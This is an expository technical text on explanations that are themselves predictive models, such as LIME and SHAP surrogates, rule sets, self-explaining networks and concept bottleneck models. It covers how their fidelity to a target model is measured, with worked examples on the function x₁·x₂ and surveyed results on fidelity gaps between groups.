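# Explanations that are themselves predictive models: local surrogates, rule sets, self-explaining networks and concept bottlenecks

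## What makes an explanation a predictive model

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to data. It takes a list of measurements describing a case, called features, and returns a prediction. The prediction may be a number, such as a price, or a class, which is one label from a fixed set. For example, a loan model might sort applicants into "will repay" and "will default". Many current models, especially deep neural networks, compute a prediction through millions of multiplications, and nobody can work out how the input led to the output by reading through them. Interpretable machine learning is the field that tries to give people a usable account of such models. The model to be explained is called the target model, written f.

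Some explanations are themselves predictive models. A person can give the same case to the explanation and to f, then check whether the two predictions match. The term "function-based explanations" for these comes from *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the formulas researchers use to judge explanations.

### Three kinds of explanation

Subhash and colleagues define an explanation as any information that passes from the model to the user. They write it E(f), or E(f, x) when it depends on a particular input x. A function-based explanation is a structure that people can read and that lets them "produce an output or reasoning given an input". Typically it yields a prediction, which can be compared with the target model's. The words "or reasoning" and "typically" leave it unclear whether a function-based explanation must return a prediction. The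 strict reading, which requires one, is more useful because the comparison needs a prediction.

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each feature mattered to a prediction. Suppose a loan model rejects an applicant, and the attribution gives debt a score of −0.4 and income a score of 0.1. The applicant can see that debt mattered more, but she cannot work out from the scores what the model would predict if she paid off half her debt. Similarly, an example-based explanation consists of selected cases from the data, such as ten typical defaulters, which do not determine a prediction for an eleventh case.

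If an explanation is itself a predictive model, any standard measure of how well one function fits another can test how well it matches f, the model it explains. Subhash and colleagues note that nothing about this task is specific to explanations. Attribution lists needed their own tests, most of which replace some features with "baseline" values and measure how much f's output changes, so the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

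### Approximating the target, or being it

The term "function-based" covers two relations between E and f. A developer may leave f as it is and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to approximate its outputs. Or the developer may build f so that people can read it, which makes f inherently interpretable. In that case E(f) = f, and the explanation is the deployed model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) connects the two by arguing that a simple model is its own best explanation and that an approximation is needed only when the original is too complex to read.

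Subhash and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about how an explanation relates to the model f. They write E(f) = f for inherently interpretable models and include two such designs among their examples. But when they discuss measurement, they describe function-based explanations as "functions designed to approximate the underlying model", and a model that is its own explanation has no separate model to approximate. The difference matters when testing an explanation. A surrogate can be wrong about f even if it agrees with f on every input tested. When E(f) = f, agreement is guaranteed by construction, so measuring it provides no information. We would still need to test whether the model predicts the world well and whether people can read it.

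Explanations can also be local, covering one input and similar inputs, or global, covering all inputs. The four designs that Subhash and colleagues give as examples are classified this way below.

| Explanation | Relation to the target | Reach | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local surrogate | Approximates f | Local | A small model, often linear, fitted near one input |
| Decision set fitted to f | Approximates f | Global | If-then rules, with a default for inputs no rule covers |
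| Self-explaining network | Is f | The function is global, each reading of it local | A linear form whose coefficients another network computes from the input |
| Concept bottleneck model (CBM) | Is f | Global from the concepts onward | Named concepts, and the step from concepts to output |

The decision set could move to a different row, because a developer who fits the rules to the data and deploys them has an inherently interpretable model. The last two entries satisfy E(f) = f only in the sense that the deployed model contains the explanation. In a self-explaining network, the coefficients for a new case do not exist until the network has run. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) notes that this makes behaviour on unseen data unpredictable. A person who has studied a hundred cases still cannot compute the next one by hand. In a CBM,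 the readable part begins at the concepts, and the stage that turns pixels into "has a red beak" is usually an ordinary, opaque neural network.

### Four cases near the border

An attribution list is not itself a predictive model, because it cannot produce a prediction without f, the model it explains. The usual way to get a prediction from the list, as Subhash and colleagues describe it, is to leave the features with the highest scores at their real values, reset the others to baseline values, and run f on the result. Comparing this output with f's original output is a fair test of whether the list picked the right features, but f produces both outputs, and the list only determines which entries to overwrite.

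Attributions that add up to the output are harder to place. Lundberg and Lee proposed treating every explanation of a prediction as a model, and showed that six existing methods share one form:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

Each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing, and φᵢ is that feature's score. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, computes the scores with a rule from game theory that averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be added. Since g takes an input and returns a prediction, it meets the strict definition of a predictive model. But its inputs only record which features of a single case are present, so they can't represent a change in a feature's value, such as a 10% rise in an applicant's income. The property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy requires g to match f only when every feature is present.

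The sign of a SHAP score does not show whether raising a feature raises the output, though people often read it that way. For example, suppose a linear model has a weight of 2 on some feature, and an applicant's value is 3 when the average is 5. If the features are independent, the SHAP score is the weight times the distance from the average, 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. The score is negative, but raising the feature raises the output. This is a minor problem in a linear model, because anyone who knows the average can recover the weight by division. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that no such fix exists in general. The theorem covers any method whose scores sum to the gap between the output and its average over a baseline, and which scores each feature on its own when the model is a plain sum. For moderately rich model classes, which easily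 include neural networks, there are pairs of models with identical scores and arbitrarily different behaviour near the input. Someone who sees only the scores therefore can't be sure of predicting better than chance whether raising a feature raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs instead.

Whether an additive list of feature scores can serve as a model of f depends on interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves that SHAP scores recover the whole function when f is a sum of one-feature functions. *InstaSHAP* (2025) adds the converse, that SHAP succeeds across a class of models only if the class is free of interactions. An additive list is therefore a predictive model of what happens to one case when features are missing, but it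 is a model of f itself only if f is additive.

A set of prototypes, meaning selected cases that stand for many others, becomes a predictive model when it comes with a measure of similarity and a rule for combining votes. Without them, it remains an example-based explanation. Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* lists both prototypes that only describe a dataset and image classifiers that predict from prototypes. One such classifier finds the k stored images most similar to a new image and returns their most common class, so showing those k images fully explains the prediction. The same images could also be used only to describe the dataset.

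Explanations in words are the last case and the one with the most recent work. A sentence such as "She was refused because of her debts" gives no prediction until someone reads it and guesses what follows. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, nonetheless treat a language model's explanation of its own answer as an interpretable model of that language model, by analogy with surrogates. They had five other language models predict its answer to a slightly changed question, with and without the explanation. Across the 18 models studied, the explanations closed 11 to 37 percent of the gap between prediction without them and perfect prediction. The explanations also misled the predictors at times, and for 5 to 15 percent of them all five predictors got the answer wrong.

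In such a test, a correct prediction may come from the reader rather than the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model only the task description and the class names, with no explanation and no sample of the target model's outputs. The target was wrong on half of the test cases, so a reader that always gave the true label would score 0.5. The language model scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Adding explanations changed its answers little, which fits their hypothesis that it was mostly solving the task for itself. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) raises the same doubt about verbal descriptions of a network's internal features, where a good score may be due to the simulating model rather than the description.

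The wording of an explanation also affects how well it helps predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, turned attribution scores into sentences and gave them to a second model to predict the target model's answer to another question about the same passage. Naming the most influential sentence of the passage raised exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points, while naming the most influential single word changed them by between −1.1 and 0.6 points.

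A verbal explanation can make a prediction on its own if it is specific enough. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, count a claim about behaviour as an explanation only if an experiment could refute it. In one of their examples, a language model misread the range of a small function. According to the explanation, the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error, which implies that neutral names should fix it. Renaming them reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. This prediction doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation, but it covers only one edit to one prompt. For any other case, a reader has to work out what the text predicts, so the function is the text together with its reader and changes when the reader does. Verbal explanations therefore fall outside the strict definition, though they can still be useful.

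### What "readable" asks for

The definition depends on the word "interpretable", which it does not define. Molnar would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as a very short tree, but allows that people may be able to understand single parts or single predictions of larger ones. Barbiero and colleagues tried to give a testable definition, proposing that a model is interpretable to a user if the user and the model reach the same result from the same input. Since the two may use different vocabularies, the proposal compares two procedures that each include a translation. In the first, the model computes its output and someone translates it into the user's terms. In the second, someone translates the input into the user's terms and the user works out the answer unaided. The model is interpretable to that user if both procedures give the same answer for every input.

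Readability is therefore always relative to a reader. It also comes in degrees, because the routes may agree on some inputs and disagree on others. Barbiero and colleagues concede that checking the condition directly is intractable, since agreement on a sample doesn't guarantee agreement on the remaining inputs. For a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels, the full table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows. They say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is a mistake (2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, and the usual estimate for atoms is near 10⁸⁰), but the check is still infeasible. At a billion rows a second it would take about forty trillion years, and a person would have to supply an answer for every row.

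Concept bottleneck models compress the input into a few named concepts and predict from those, so a person can check the step from concepts to prediction. With ten yes-or-no concepts, that step can be written as a table of 1,024 rows, which a patient person could read in full. They would still have to trust the step from the input to the concepts.

A year later, largely the same group went further. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) call a user's ability to predict the output "essential (but not enough)", and also ask that the model have a form the user can reason with. Their example is a probabilistic version of exclusive-or, a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that favours "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. A student who thinks only in weighted sums, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, with a cut-off between no and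 yes, cannot represent this function. Whatever the weights, the scores for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as the scores for (0,1) and (1,0), but exclusive-or needs the first two scores below the cut-off and the other two above it. A researcher who can also use the bent line max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) can match the function exactly, so it is readable to her but not to the student.

### The running example

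The running example from here on is a target with the same checkerboard pattern, extended to all real values of its two features. The target function multiplies the features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, and a case is positive when the product is above zero.

| Sign of x₁ | Sign of x₂ | Example | Output | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | (2, 3) | 6 | Positive |
| − | + | (−2, 3) | −6 | Not positive |
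| − | − | (−2, −3) | 6 | Positive |
| + | − | (2, −3) | −6 | Not positive |

If either input is zero, the product is zero and the case is not positive. Raising x₁ by one changes the output by exactly x₂, so the same step raises the output when x₂ is positive and lowers it when x₂ is negative. The sign of x₁ alone does not determine the class, and reversing the signs of both inputs leaves the output unchanged. Nobody would need this formula explained in practice, but it can stand in for an opaque target because anyone can work out the right answer by hand and see exactly where an explanation departs from it.

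## Measuring agreement between explanation and target

To measure fidelity, someone chooses a set of inputs, runs both the explanation and the target model on each, and averages how far apart the two predictions are. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, write this as

(1/N) Σ L( f(x), E(f)(x) )

The sum runs over the N chosen inputs x, E(f)(x) is the explanation's prediction for x, and L is a rule for scoring a pair of predictions. The formula does not use true outcomes.

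### Common scores

Measured agreement can vary greatly with the choice of L. In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ is explained near (2, 3) by its tangent plane at that point, g(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6. On four test cases, g matches f exactly in three and is badly wrong in the other.

| Input | f | g | Class from f | Class from g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6 | 6 | Positive | Positive |
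| (−2, 3) | −6 | −6 | Not positive | Not positive |
| (−2, −3) | 6 | −18 | Positive | Not positive |
| (2, −3) | −6 | −6 | Not positive | Not positive |

The classes match in 75% of cases. The false positive rate, the share of f's negatives that g classifies as positive, is zero. The false negative rate, the share of f's positives that g classifies as negative, is 50%. Subhash and colleagues suggest these two rates for users who care more about one kind of error than the other.

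The mean squared error is 24²/4 = 144. R² compares this error with the variance of f's outputs, which is 36 here, so R² = 1 − 144/36 = −3. A perfect match would give 1, and predicting f's average for every case would give 0. By this score g is much worse than a constant, although it gets three cases exactly right. Another common score, AUROC, is the chance that g ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, using f's outputs to label the cases. Here it is 0.5, the same as guessing.

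The share of matching classes is also misleadingly high when f nearly always gives the same answer. Balagopalan and colleagues trained one target on law-school data to predict similar bar exam pass rates across racial groups, and it predicted that over 99% of students would pass. An explanation that always predicts a pass would match that target more than 99% of the time.

### Fidelity and accuracy

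A surrogate that copies a bad model well has high fidelity and low accuracy. Even when the target is good, fidelity only loosely constrains the surrogate's accuracy. Suppose the target f is right about a yes-or-no outcome 80% of the time, and the surrogate matches f 90% of the time. Each disagreement changes a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one, so the surrogate's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

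Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate's R² was 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs. The network scored 0.87 against the true costs, and an ordinary linear model trained directly on them scored 0.78, so the surrogate predicted costs less accurately than a linear model fitted without the network.

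The gap between 0.67 and 0.78 is suspiciously large. If both linear models minimised squared error on the same cases that Eshbaugh used for scoring, the figures would imply that a simple linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. More likely, the fitting and scoring cases differed, so the exact size of the gap should not carry much weight.

Eshbaugh's test on California house prices also shows that a surrogate's fidelity can stay about the same while its accuracy relative to the network changes. The training data came from the middle 80% of the income range. Fidelity was about 0.65 both there and in the richest tenth, which the models had not seen. The surrogate's root-mean-square error in predicting prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range, but 0.086 lower in the richest tenth.

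Under one assumption, fidelity does translate into accuracy. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, makes the link through the Brier loss, which scores a probability forecast q as (q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Assume that the event happens with exactly the probability f that the target model reports. The surrogate's expected loss is then

f(q − 1)² + (1 − f)q² = q² − 2qf + f

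Setting q = f gives the target's own expected loss, f − f². The difference between the two is

(q² − 2qf + f) − (f − f²) = (q − f)²

So the squared disagreement between the two probabilities equals the extra Brier loss from using the surrogate in place of the target. With f = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the target's expected loss is 0.16 and the surrogate's is 0.20, and the difference of 0.04 is 0.2². This result depends on the assumption that the target's probability is the true one. If the true probability is 0.6, the surrogate's expected loss is 0.24 and the target's is 0.28, so the squared disagreement penalizes the surrogate even though it is the better forecaster.

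### Agreement at a single input

Exact agreement at one input is easy to achieve. The constant function g = 6 matches the running example at (2, 3) but gives no information about how f behaves anywhere else. Lundberg and Lee require this kind of agreement of SHAP and call it local accuracy. When Balagopalan and colleagues tested SHAP with all features included, it matched the target for every person, because they tested each explanation only on the person it was made for.

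A miss at that input is still a fault, because that is the case the reader is looking at. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, therefore require a linear explanation to reproduce f's output at the explained input, a condition they call anchoring. They compared their method with LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016), which fits a small model to f's outputs on altered copies of one input. LIME systematically failed the anchoring condition but sometimes had a lower average error than the anchored explanations. Koriche and colleagues traced this advantage to the failure itself, since a model that is free to miss one point can fit the others better.

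Koriche and colleagues also use a stricter test called relevance error. It measures how far f's output on the original input differs from its outputs on all inputs to which the same explanation applies. Suppose a bank's approval of a loan is explained by the applicant's income and low debts. A relevance error of 0.02 means that 2% of applicants who meet both conditions would be refused.

Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is intractable for neural networks, but the error can be bounded using fidelity loss. For an anchored explanation with k features, the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the squared-error fidelity loss, where σ measures how tightly the test inputs cluster around the explained one. With five features, the multiplier is 32 when the inputs are spread evenly (σ = 0) and about 1.3 when σ = 3. Good average fidelity is therefore much stronger evidence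 of low relevance error when the test inputs are close to the explained one.

### Agreement in changes

Another approach compares changes in output. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, start from an input x, subtract a random change I, and check whether the explanation's weights Φ predict how much the output drops:

infidelity = average of ( I·Φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

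Subhash and colleagues call this measure local infidelity, and lower values are better. (Their printed version for linear explanations has one difference reversed, so a perfect set of weights would not score zero.) The measure compares only changes in output, so the explanation's constant term has no effect. In the running example, 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 100 has the same infidelity at (2, 3) as 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6, although its output at that point is wrong by 106.

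The best weights depend on which changes the tester tries. For very small changes around (2, 3), the best weights are the slopes, 3 and 2. But if the tester only sets both features to zero, the output drops by 6, while the slopes predict a drop of 2·3 + 3·2 = 12, so their infidelity is (12 − 6)² = 36. Weights of 3 and 0 would have an infidelity of zero, as would weights of 0 and 2.

Subhash and colleagues' remark that LIME's explanations are optimal for local infidelity is true only under conditions that LIME does not usually meet. The test has to draw the same altered inputs as LIME and weight them by closeness to the original in the same way. LIME also has to drop its complexity penalty, which trades fidelity for a shorter explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* includes such a penalty in LIME's objective, and *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*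 (2021) reports that the default software also sorts feature values into bins before fitting.

Even with all of this matched, LIME fits f's outputs, whereas infidelity concerns changes from f(x). Suppose the altered copies of (2, 3) are made by setting features to zero. The output is 6 when both features are present and 0 in the other three cases. An equally weighted least-squares fit to these four outputs, with a constant term, gives each feature a score of 3. Infidelity instead compares the sum of the removed features' scores with the drop in output, which is 6 whenever any feature is removed. The scores that minimize infidelity are 4 and 4, which give an infidelity of 3, compared with 4.5 for LIME-style scores of 3 and 3.

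The two methods give the same weights if the fit has to pass through f(x) or if the sampled changes average to zero. Changes that remove features can't average to zero, because they only take something away. Yeh and colleagues list several methods that minimise infidelity for some choice of changes. Their list includes SHAP's Shapley values but not LIME.

### The test inputs decide the score

The plane g = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6 differs from the running example by (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3). Suppose the tester draws inputs around (2, 3) by adding independent normal noise with standard deviation s to each feature. R² is then 13/(13 + s²), which is 0.93 for s = 1 and 0.34 for s = 5. If the tester keeps s = 1 but centres the inputs on (0, 0), R² falls to −49. Only the test inputs change across these three results. Refitting would not improve R² around (2, 3), because g is the best linear fit there for every s.

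In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved a general version of this, which they call a "no free lunch" theorem. If f lies outside the class of allowed explanations, then any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has an error in some other neighbourhood at least as large as the worst-case error of the best explanation in the class. To prove this, they take the input where the explanation does worst and build a neighbourhood that contains it. In the running example on the square from −1 to 1, every linear explanation is off by at least 1 at some corner, even though f only ranges from −1 to 1.

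The bad neighbourhood may not be one anybody cares about, but the theorem does mean that a fidelity figure is meaningless without a description of the test inputs. Those inputs should also be different from the ones used to fit the surrogate. Han and colleagues point out that LIME implementations do not set aside samples for testing, so the surrogate can overfit to the few altered inputs used to fit it.

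Real data show the same dependence. In Eshbaugh's housing test, the surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in the middle of the income range but 0.289 in the poorest tenth.

### Burger's experiments with local surrogates

A squared disagreement of 0.05 is hard to judge in isolation. If f's probabilities all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, a constant 0.5 would do far better than that. Burger therefore compares the surrogate g with a simple reference predictor r, in a score called Target-Model Skill:

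skill = 1 − (squared disagreement of g with f) / (squared disagreement of r with f)

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means g is worse than the reference. If r is f's average over the test inputs, skill equals R². Burger sets r to f's average over the inputs used to fit the surrogate.

In the first experiment, Burger used a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then picked 50 inputs where the network was almost undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each input, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 randomly shifted copies and tested it on 4,500 new ones.

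| Distance from the explained input | Share of test inputs | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Disagreement near the explained input was twice the overall figure. The overall figure is the average of the three regions weighted by their shares, so the region that matters most to the reader barely affected it. At the explained inputs, the surrogate was off by 0.19 on average. Since the network's probability there was about 0.5, the surrogate typically gave about 0.3 or 0.7. Fitting the surrogate to f's probabilities, rather than to its yes-or-no decisions, made almost no difference.

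Burger's design makes a large gap likely. The random shifts had a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, while the crescents span only about 3 units by 1.5. Most of the fitting data therefore lay far from the point of interest, and all 50 points sat on a boundary where the network's output changes quickly. The experiment shows that average agreement can be good even when agreement at the centre is poor, but not how often this happens in practice.

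The second experiment tested whether the altered inputs were possible. Burger added normally distributed noise to five numerical features in 250 people's records from Adult, a dataset of US census records on income. With independent noise, 72.86% of the results broke a physical constraint. Preserving the correlations between features did not help (73.20%), but resampling nearby real records produced no violations.

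Two columns, capital gains and capital losses, account for most of the 73%. Neither can be negative, and for most people both are zero. Noise pushes each below zero half the time, so at least one goes negative in three cases out of four. When Burger ran LIME's own sampler on six features that did not include those columns, only 0.211% of the altered inputs broke a physical constraint. The inputs should therefore be checked for each dataset, since the 73% does not carry over to others.

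In the third experiment, Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people, using several ways of sampling around each person, and tested each explanation on the 50 most similar people in a held-out set. Squared disagreement stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066 for the five sampling methods built from nearby real records, but the coefficients changed. Shuffling columns to break the links between features changed which feature had the largest coefficient in 16 to 20% of cases, and drawing a new sample from the same pool changed it in 8%.

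A toy case shows why. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the test inputs, then 5x₁ and 5x₂ make identical predictions, although one explanation gives all the weight to x₁ and the other to x₂. Agreement on predictions is therefore weak evidence that the coefficients are right. LIME's own sampler was worse on both measures, with a disagreement of 0.0172 and a different top feature in 90% of cases. It also sampled more widely and from a different population than the other five methods, so Burger does not attribute the difference to any single cause.

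### Differences between groups of people

Average agreement can also hide poor agreement for some groups. Balagopalan and colleagues tested for this in 2022 on four datasets, covering income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. The targets were logistic regressions and neural networks. The explanations were LIME, SHAP and two kinds of global surrogate: small decision trees and generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. For each combination, they measured how far fidelity for the group with the lowest fidelity fell below the overall average, and how much fidelity differed between groups.

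For LIME, the shortfall ranged from 0.1 to 21.4 percentage points, with the largest on the bar exam data. The gap between groups ranged from 0.3 to 20.6 points. Global surrogates had shortfalls of up to 13.5 points. Overall fidelity was above 85% throughout, so a reader who saw only the average would have missed these differences. The large LIME gaps occurred when the target was a neural network. For logistic regressions, which are closer to LIME's linear form, the gaps never exceeded 2.4 points. The minority group did not always have the worst explanations.

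These gaps matter to anyone who uses a surrogate to audit a model for bias. Suppose f approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, while the surrogate approves 50% of each. An audit of the surrogate would miss the 20-point difference in approval rates. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the surrogate's error in this difference is exactly the difference between the groups' average signed errors, which here are −10 and +10 points. High overall fidelity does not prevent this, because the errors within a group may all be in the same direction.

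Retraining the surrogates helped only partly. One method refits LIME with extra weight on the cases it first got wrong. It narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets with neural-network targets and had no effect on the fourth. Training the decision trees on data with equal numbers from each group had no consistent effect.

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes of these gaps by simulating data in which one problem could be varied at a time, and measured LIME's fidelity with the same gap measures. Having few examples from one group produced gaps of at most 1.6 points. The largest gap, 27.63 points, appeared when the target was a neural network and the features related to the outcome differently in the two groups. On the Adult data, the gaps were between 4.6 and 7.8 points even with equal numbers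 of men and women in training. If this holds more widely, collecting more data from an underrepresented group won't be enough to fix the explanations for that group.

In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) found gender differences in six feature-attribution methods across five language models. Their tests included pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, and the differences persisted when the models' training data were balanced. They tested faithfulness by removing or masking words and measuring how the output changed, so their results apply to attribution lists and can't be compared directly with the surrogate figures. The 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* still treats unequal explanation quality as an open problem, and its measures of quality include stability and complexity as well as fidelity.

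### Same outputs, different computation

Even perfect agreement on every possible input leaves something out. Compare the running example with another formula:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂

h(x₁, x₂) = [ (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² ] / 4

Expanding the squares shows that h equals x₁·x₂ for all inputs, so comparing outputs can't distinguish it from f, even though f performs one multiplication while h adds, subtracts and squares. Subhash and colleagues describe fidelity as capturing a model's "true underlying decision-making process", but their formula for function-based explanations compares only outputs, so it can't establish that an explanation captures that process.

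Whether this is a problem depends on what h is used for. For someone who wants to predict f's answers, h is as good as f. But an engineer who relied on h to repair f by changing one of f's internal steps would look for a squaring operation that f does not contain.

More often, two functions agree on the tested inputs and differ elsewhere. Suppose a lender's model relies on postcodes, and nearly all low-income applicants in the data live in the same few postcodes. A surrogate that uses only income could match the model almost perfectly. A wealthy applicant from one of those postcodes would expose the difference, but such applicants may be rare or missing in the test data. Burger's second experiment is a good reason to avoid impossible inputs, but a test that stays too close to typical inputs can miss the ones on which two explanations differ.

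When a model is its own explanation, E(f) = f and agreement is automatically perfect. A linear model with 10,000 weights therefore gets the same score as one with three, and so does a concept bottleneck model whose "red beak" value actually responds to the background of the photograph. Evaluations of these models need to test whether a person can follow the computation and whether its parts mean what their names suggest.

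## Fitting a sparse linear model around one input

Even a complicated function may be nearly linear close to a single input. A linear model with a few weights can therefore describe f well around one loan applicant, even though no such model describes it well for all applicants. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the best-known method that uses this local approximation. It needs only f's outputs, so it works with any kind of model.

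### How LIME works

Suppose f gives a forum post a 0.9 probability of being about atheism, and someone wants to know which words are responsible. The procedure in *Why Should I Trust You?* has six steps:

1. Describe the input with on/off features that a person can read. In a text, each feature records whether a word is present. In an image, each feature records whether a patch of similar pixels, called a superpixel, is visible or grey. The target itself may use quite different features.
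2. Make altered copies of the input by switching random sets of these features off.
3. Run f on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original. The kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
5. Select K features with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero.
6. Fit a linear model on those K features by weighted least squares. Its weights are the explanation.

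In symbols, LIME looks for the model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

The sum runs over the altered copies, where z′ is the on/off description of a copy, z is the same copy in the form that f accepts, and π(z) is its weight. L is the fidelity term and Ω is the complexity term. In the linear version, Ω is zero for a model with at most K weights and infinite for any other, so K is a hard limit. Step 5 uses Lasso because finding the best K features exactly would take too long.

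The choice of on/off features limits what an explanation can express. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches will not reveal the reason, because the tone is spread over the whole picture.

### The 2016 tests

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews, and restricted them so that no prediction used more than 10 words. LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right features when a model uses only a few, but weaker evidence that it does so for a network that uses thousands.

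The tests with people used two classifiers that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The original scored 94.0% on test posts from the same collection but only 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere, because it relied on words that were linked to a class only by accident in that collection. For example, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism class. A second version, trained with many such words removed, scored lower on the test posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by test accuracy would have meant choosing the classifier that did worse on new data.

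In each condition, 100 crowd workers saw explanations of at most six words each for a handful of posts, then picked the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. They were good at picking the better classifier in every condition, including one that replaced LIME with a simple procedure for removing influential words one by one. They did better with LIME than with that procedure, and better when an algorithm selected posts that covered many different important words than when the posts were chosen at random.

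Other crowd workers, who knew nothing about machine learning, marked words to delete from the worse classifier. Over three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, this raised its accuracy on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

In the best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then the same images with LIME's explanations.

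| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the students answered the same questions twice about the same pictures, and no comparison group looked again without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from having more time to think. Reliance on snow is also unusually easy to spot, because the explanation highlights a patch of background. It would be harder to spot a classifier that misused the animals' colouring.

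### A fit worked by hand

The running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, shows what a local linear fit captures and what it misses. Take the input (2, 1), where f is 2, and make copies by adding independent Gaussian noise e₁ and e₂ with standard deviation s to the raw feature values. For each copy,

f = (2 + e₁)(1 + e₂) = 2 + e₁ + 2e₂ + e₁e₂

The first three terms are already linear. The last is uncorrelated with both e₁ and e₂, so no linear model can capture any of it. The best linear fit is therefore

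g = 2 + 1·(x₁ − 2) + 2·(x₂ − 1)

Its mean squared error is the average of (e₁e₂)², which is s⁴. The variance of f's outputs is s² + 4s² + s⁴, so

R² = 1 − s⁴/(5s² + s⁴) = 5/(5 + s²)

This gives 0.95 for s = 0.5 and 0.36 for s = 3. The weights are 1 and 2 in both cases, so someone who sees only the weights cannot tell the good fit from the poor one. *Why Should I Trust You?* suggests estimating fidelity on the altered copies and showing it to the user with the explanation, which would solve this problem.

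As with the tangent plane at (2, 3), all of the error comes from changing both features at once. If only one changes, e₁e₂ is zero and g is exact at any distance.

A limit of K = 1 would keep only x₂, which has the larger weight. The fit becomes 2 + 2·(x₂ − 1), and R² falls to 4/(5 + s²), or 0.76 for s = 0.5.

The method fails at (0, 0). The function f is e₁e₂ there, so the best linear fit is the constant zero and R² is zero however small s is. A reader who sees two zero weights might conclude that neither feature matters, even though a tiny step from this point can lead to either class.

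For most functions, the spread of the copies changes the weights as well as the quality of the fit. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted logistic regressions to a neural network's outputs inside circles of different sizes around one point. One feature's coefficient was positive for the largest circle and negative for smaller ones. They recommend fitting surrogates over a range of sizes, because no single size is right and the size at which a coefficient changes sign is informative.

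### What LIME's coefficients converge to

By default, LIME's software for tables cuts each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, whereas the worked fit uses raw feature values. To make a copy, the software picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from it. Each on/off feature records whether the copy's value is in the same bin as the original's, and the copy's weight depends only on how many of its values are in a different bin.

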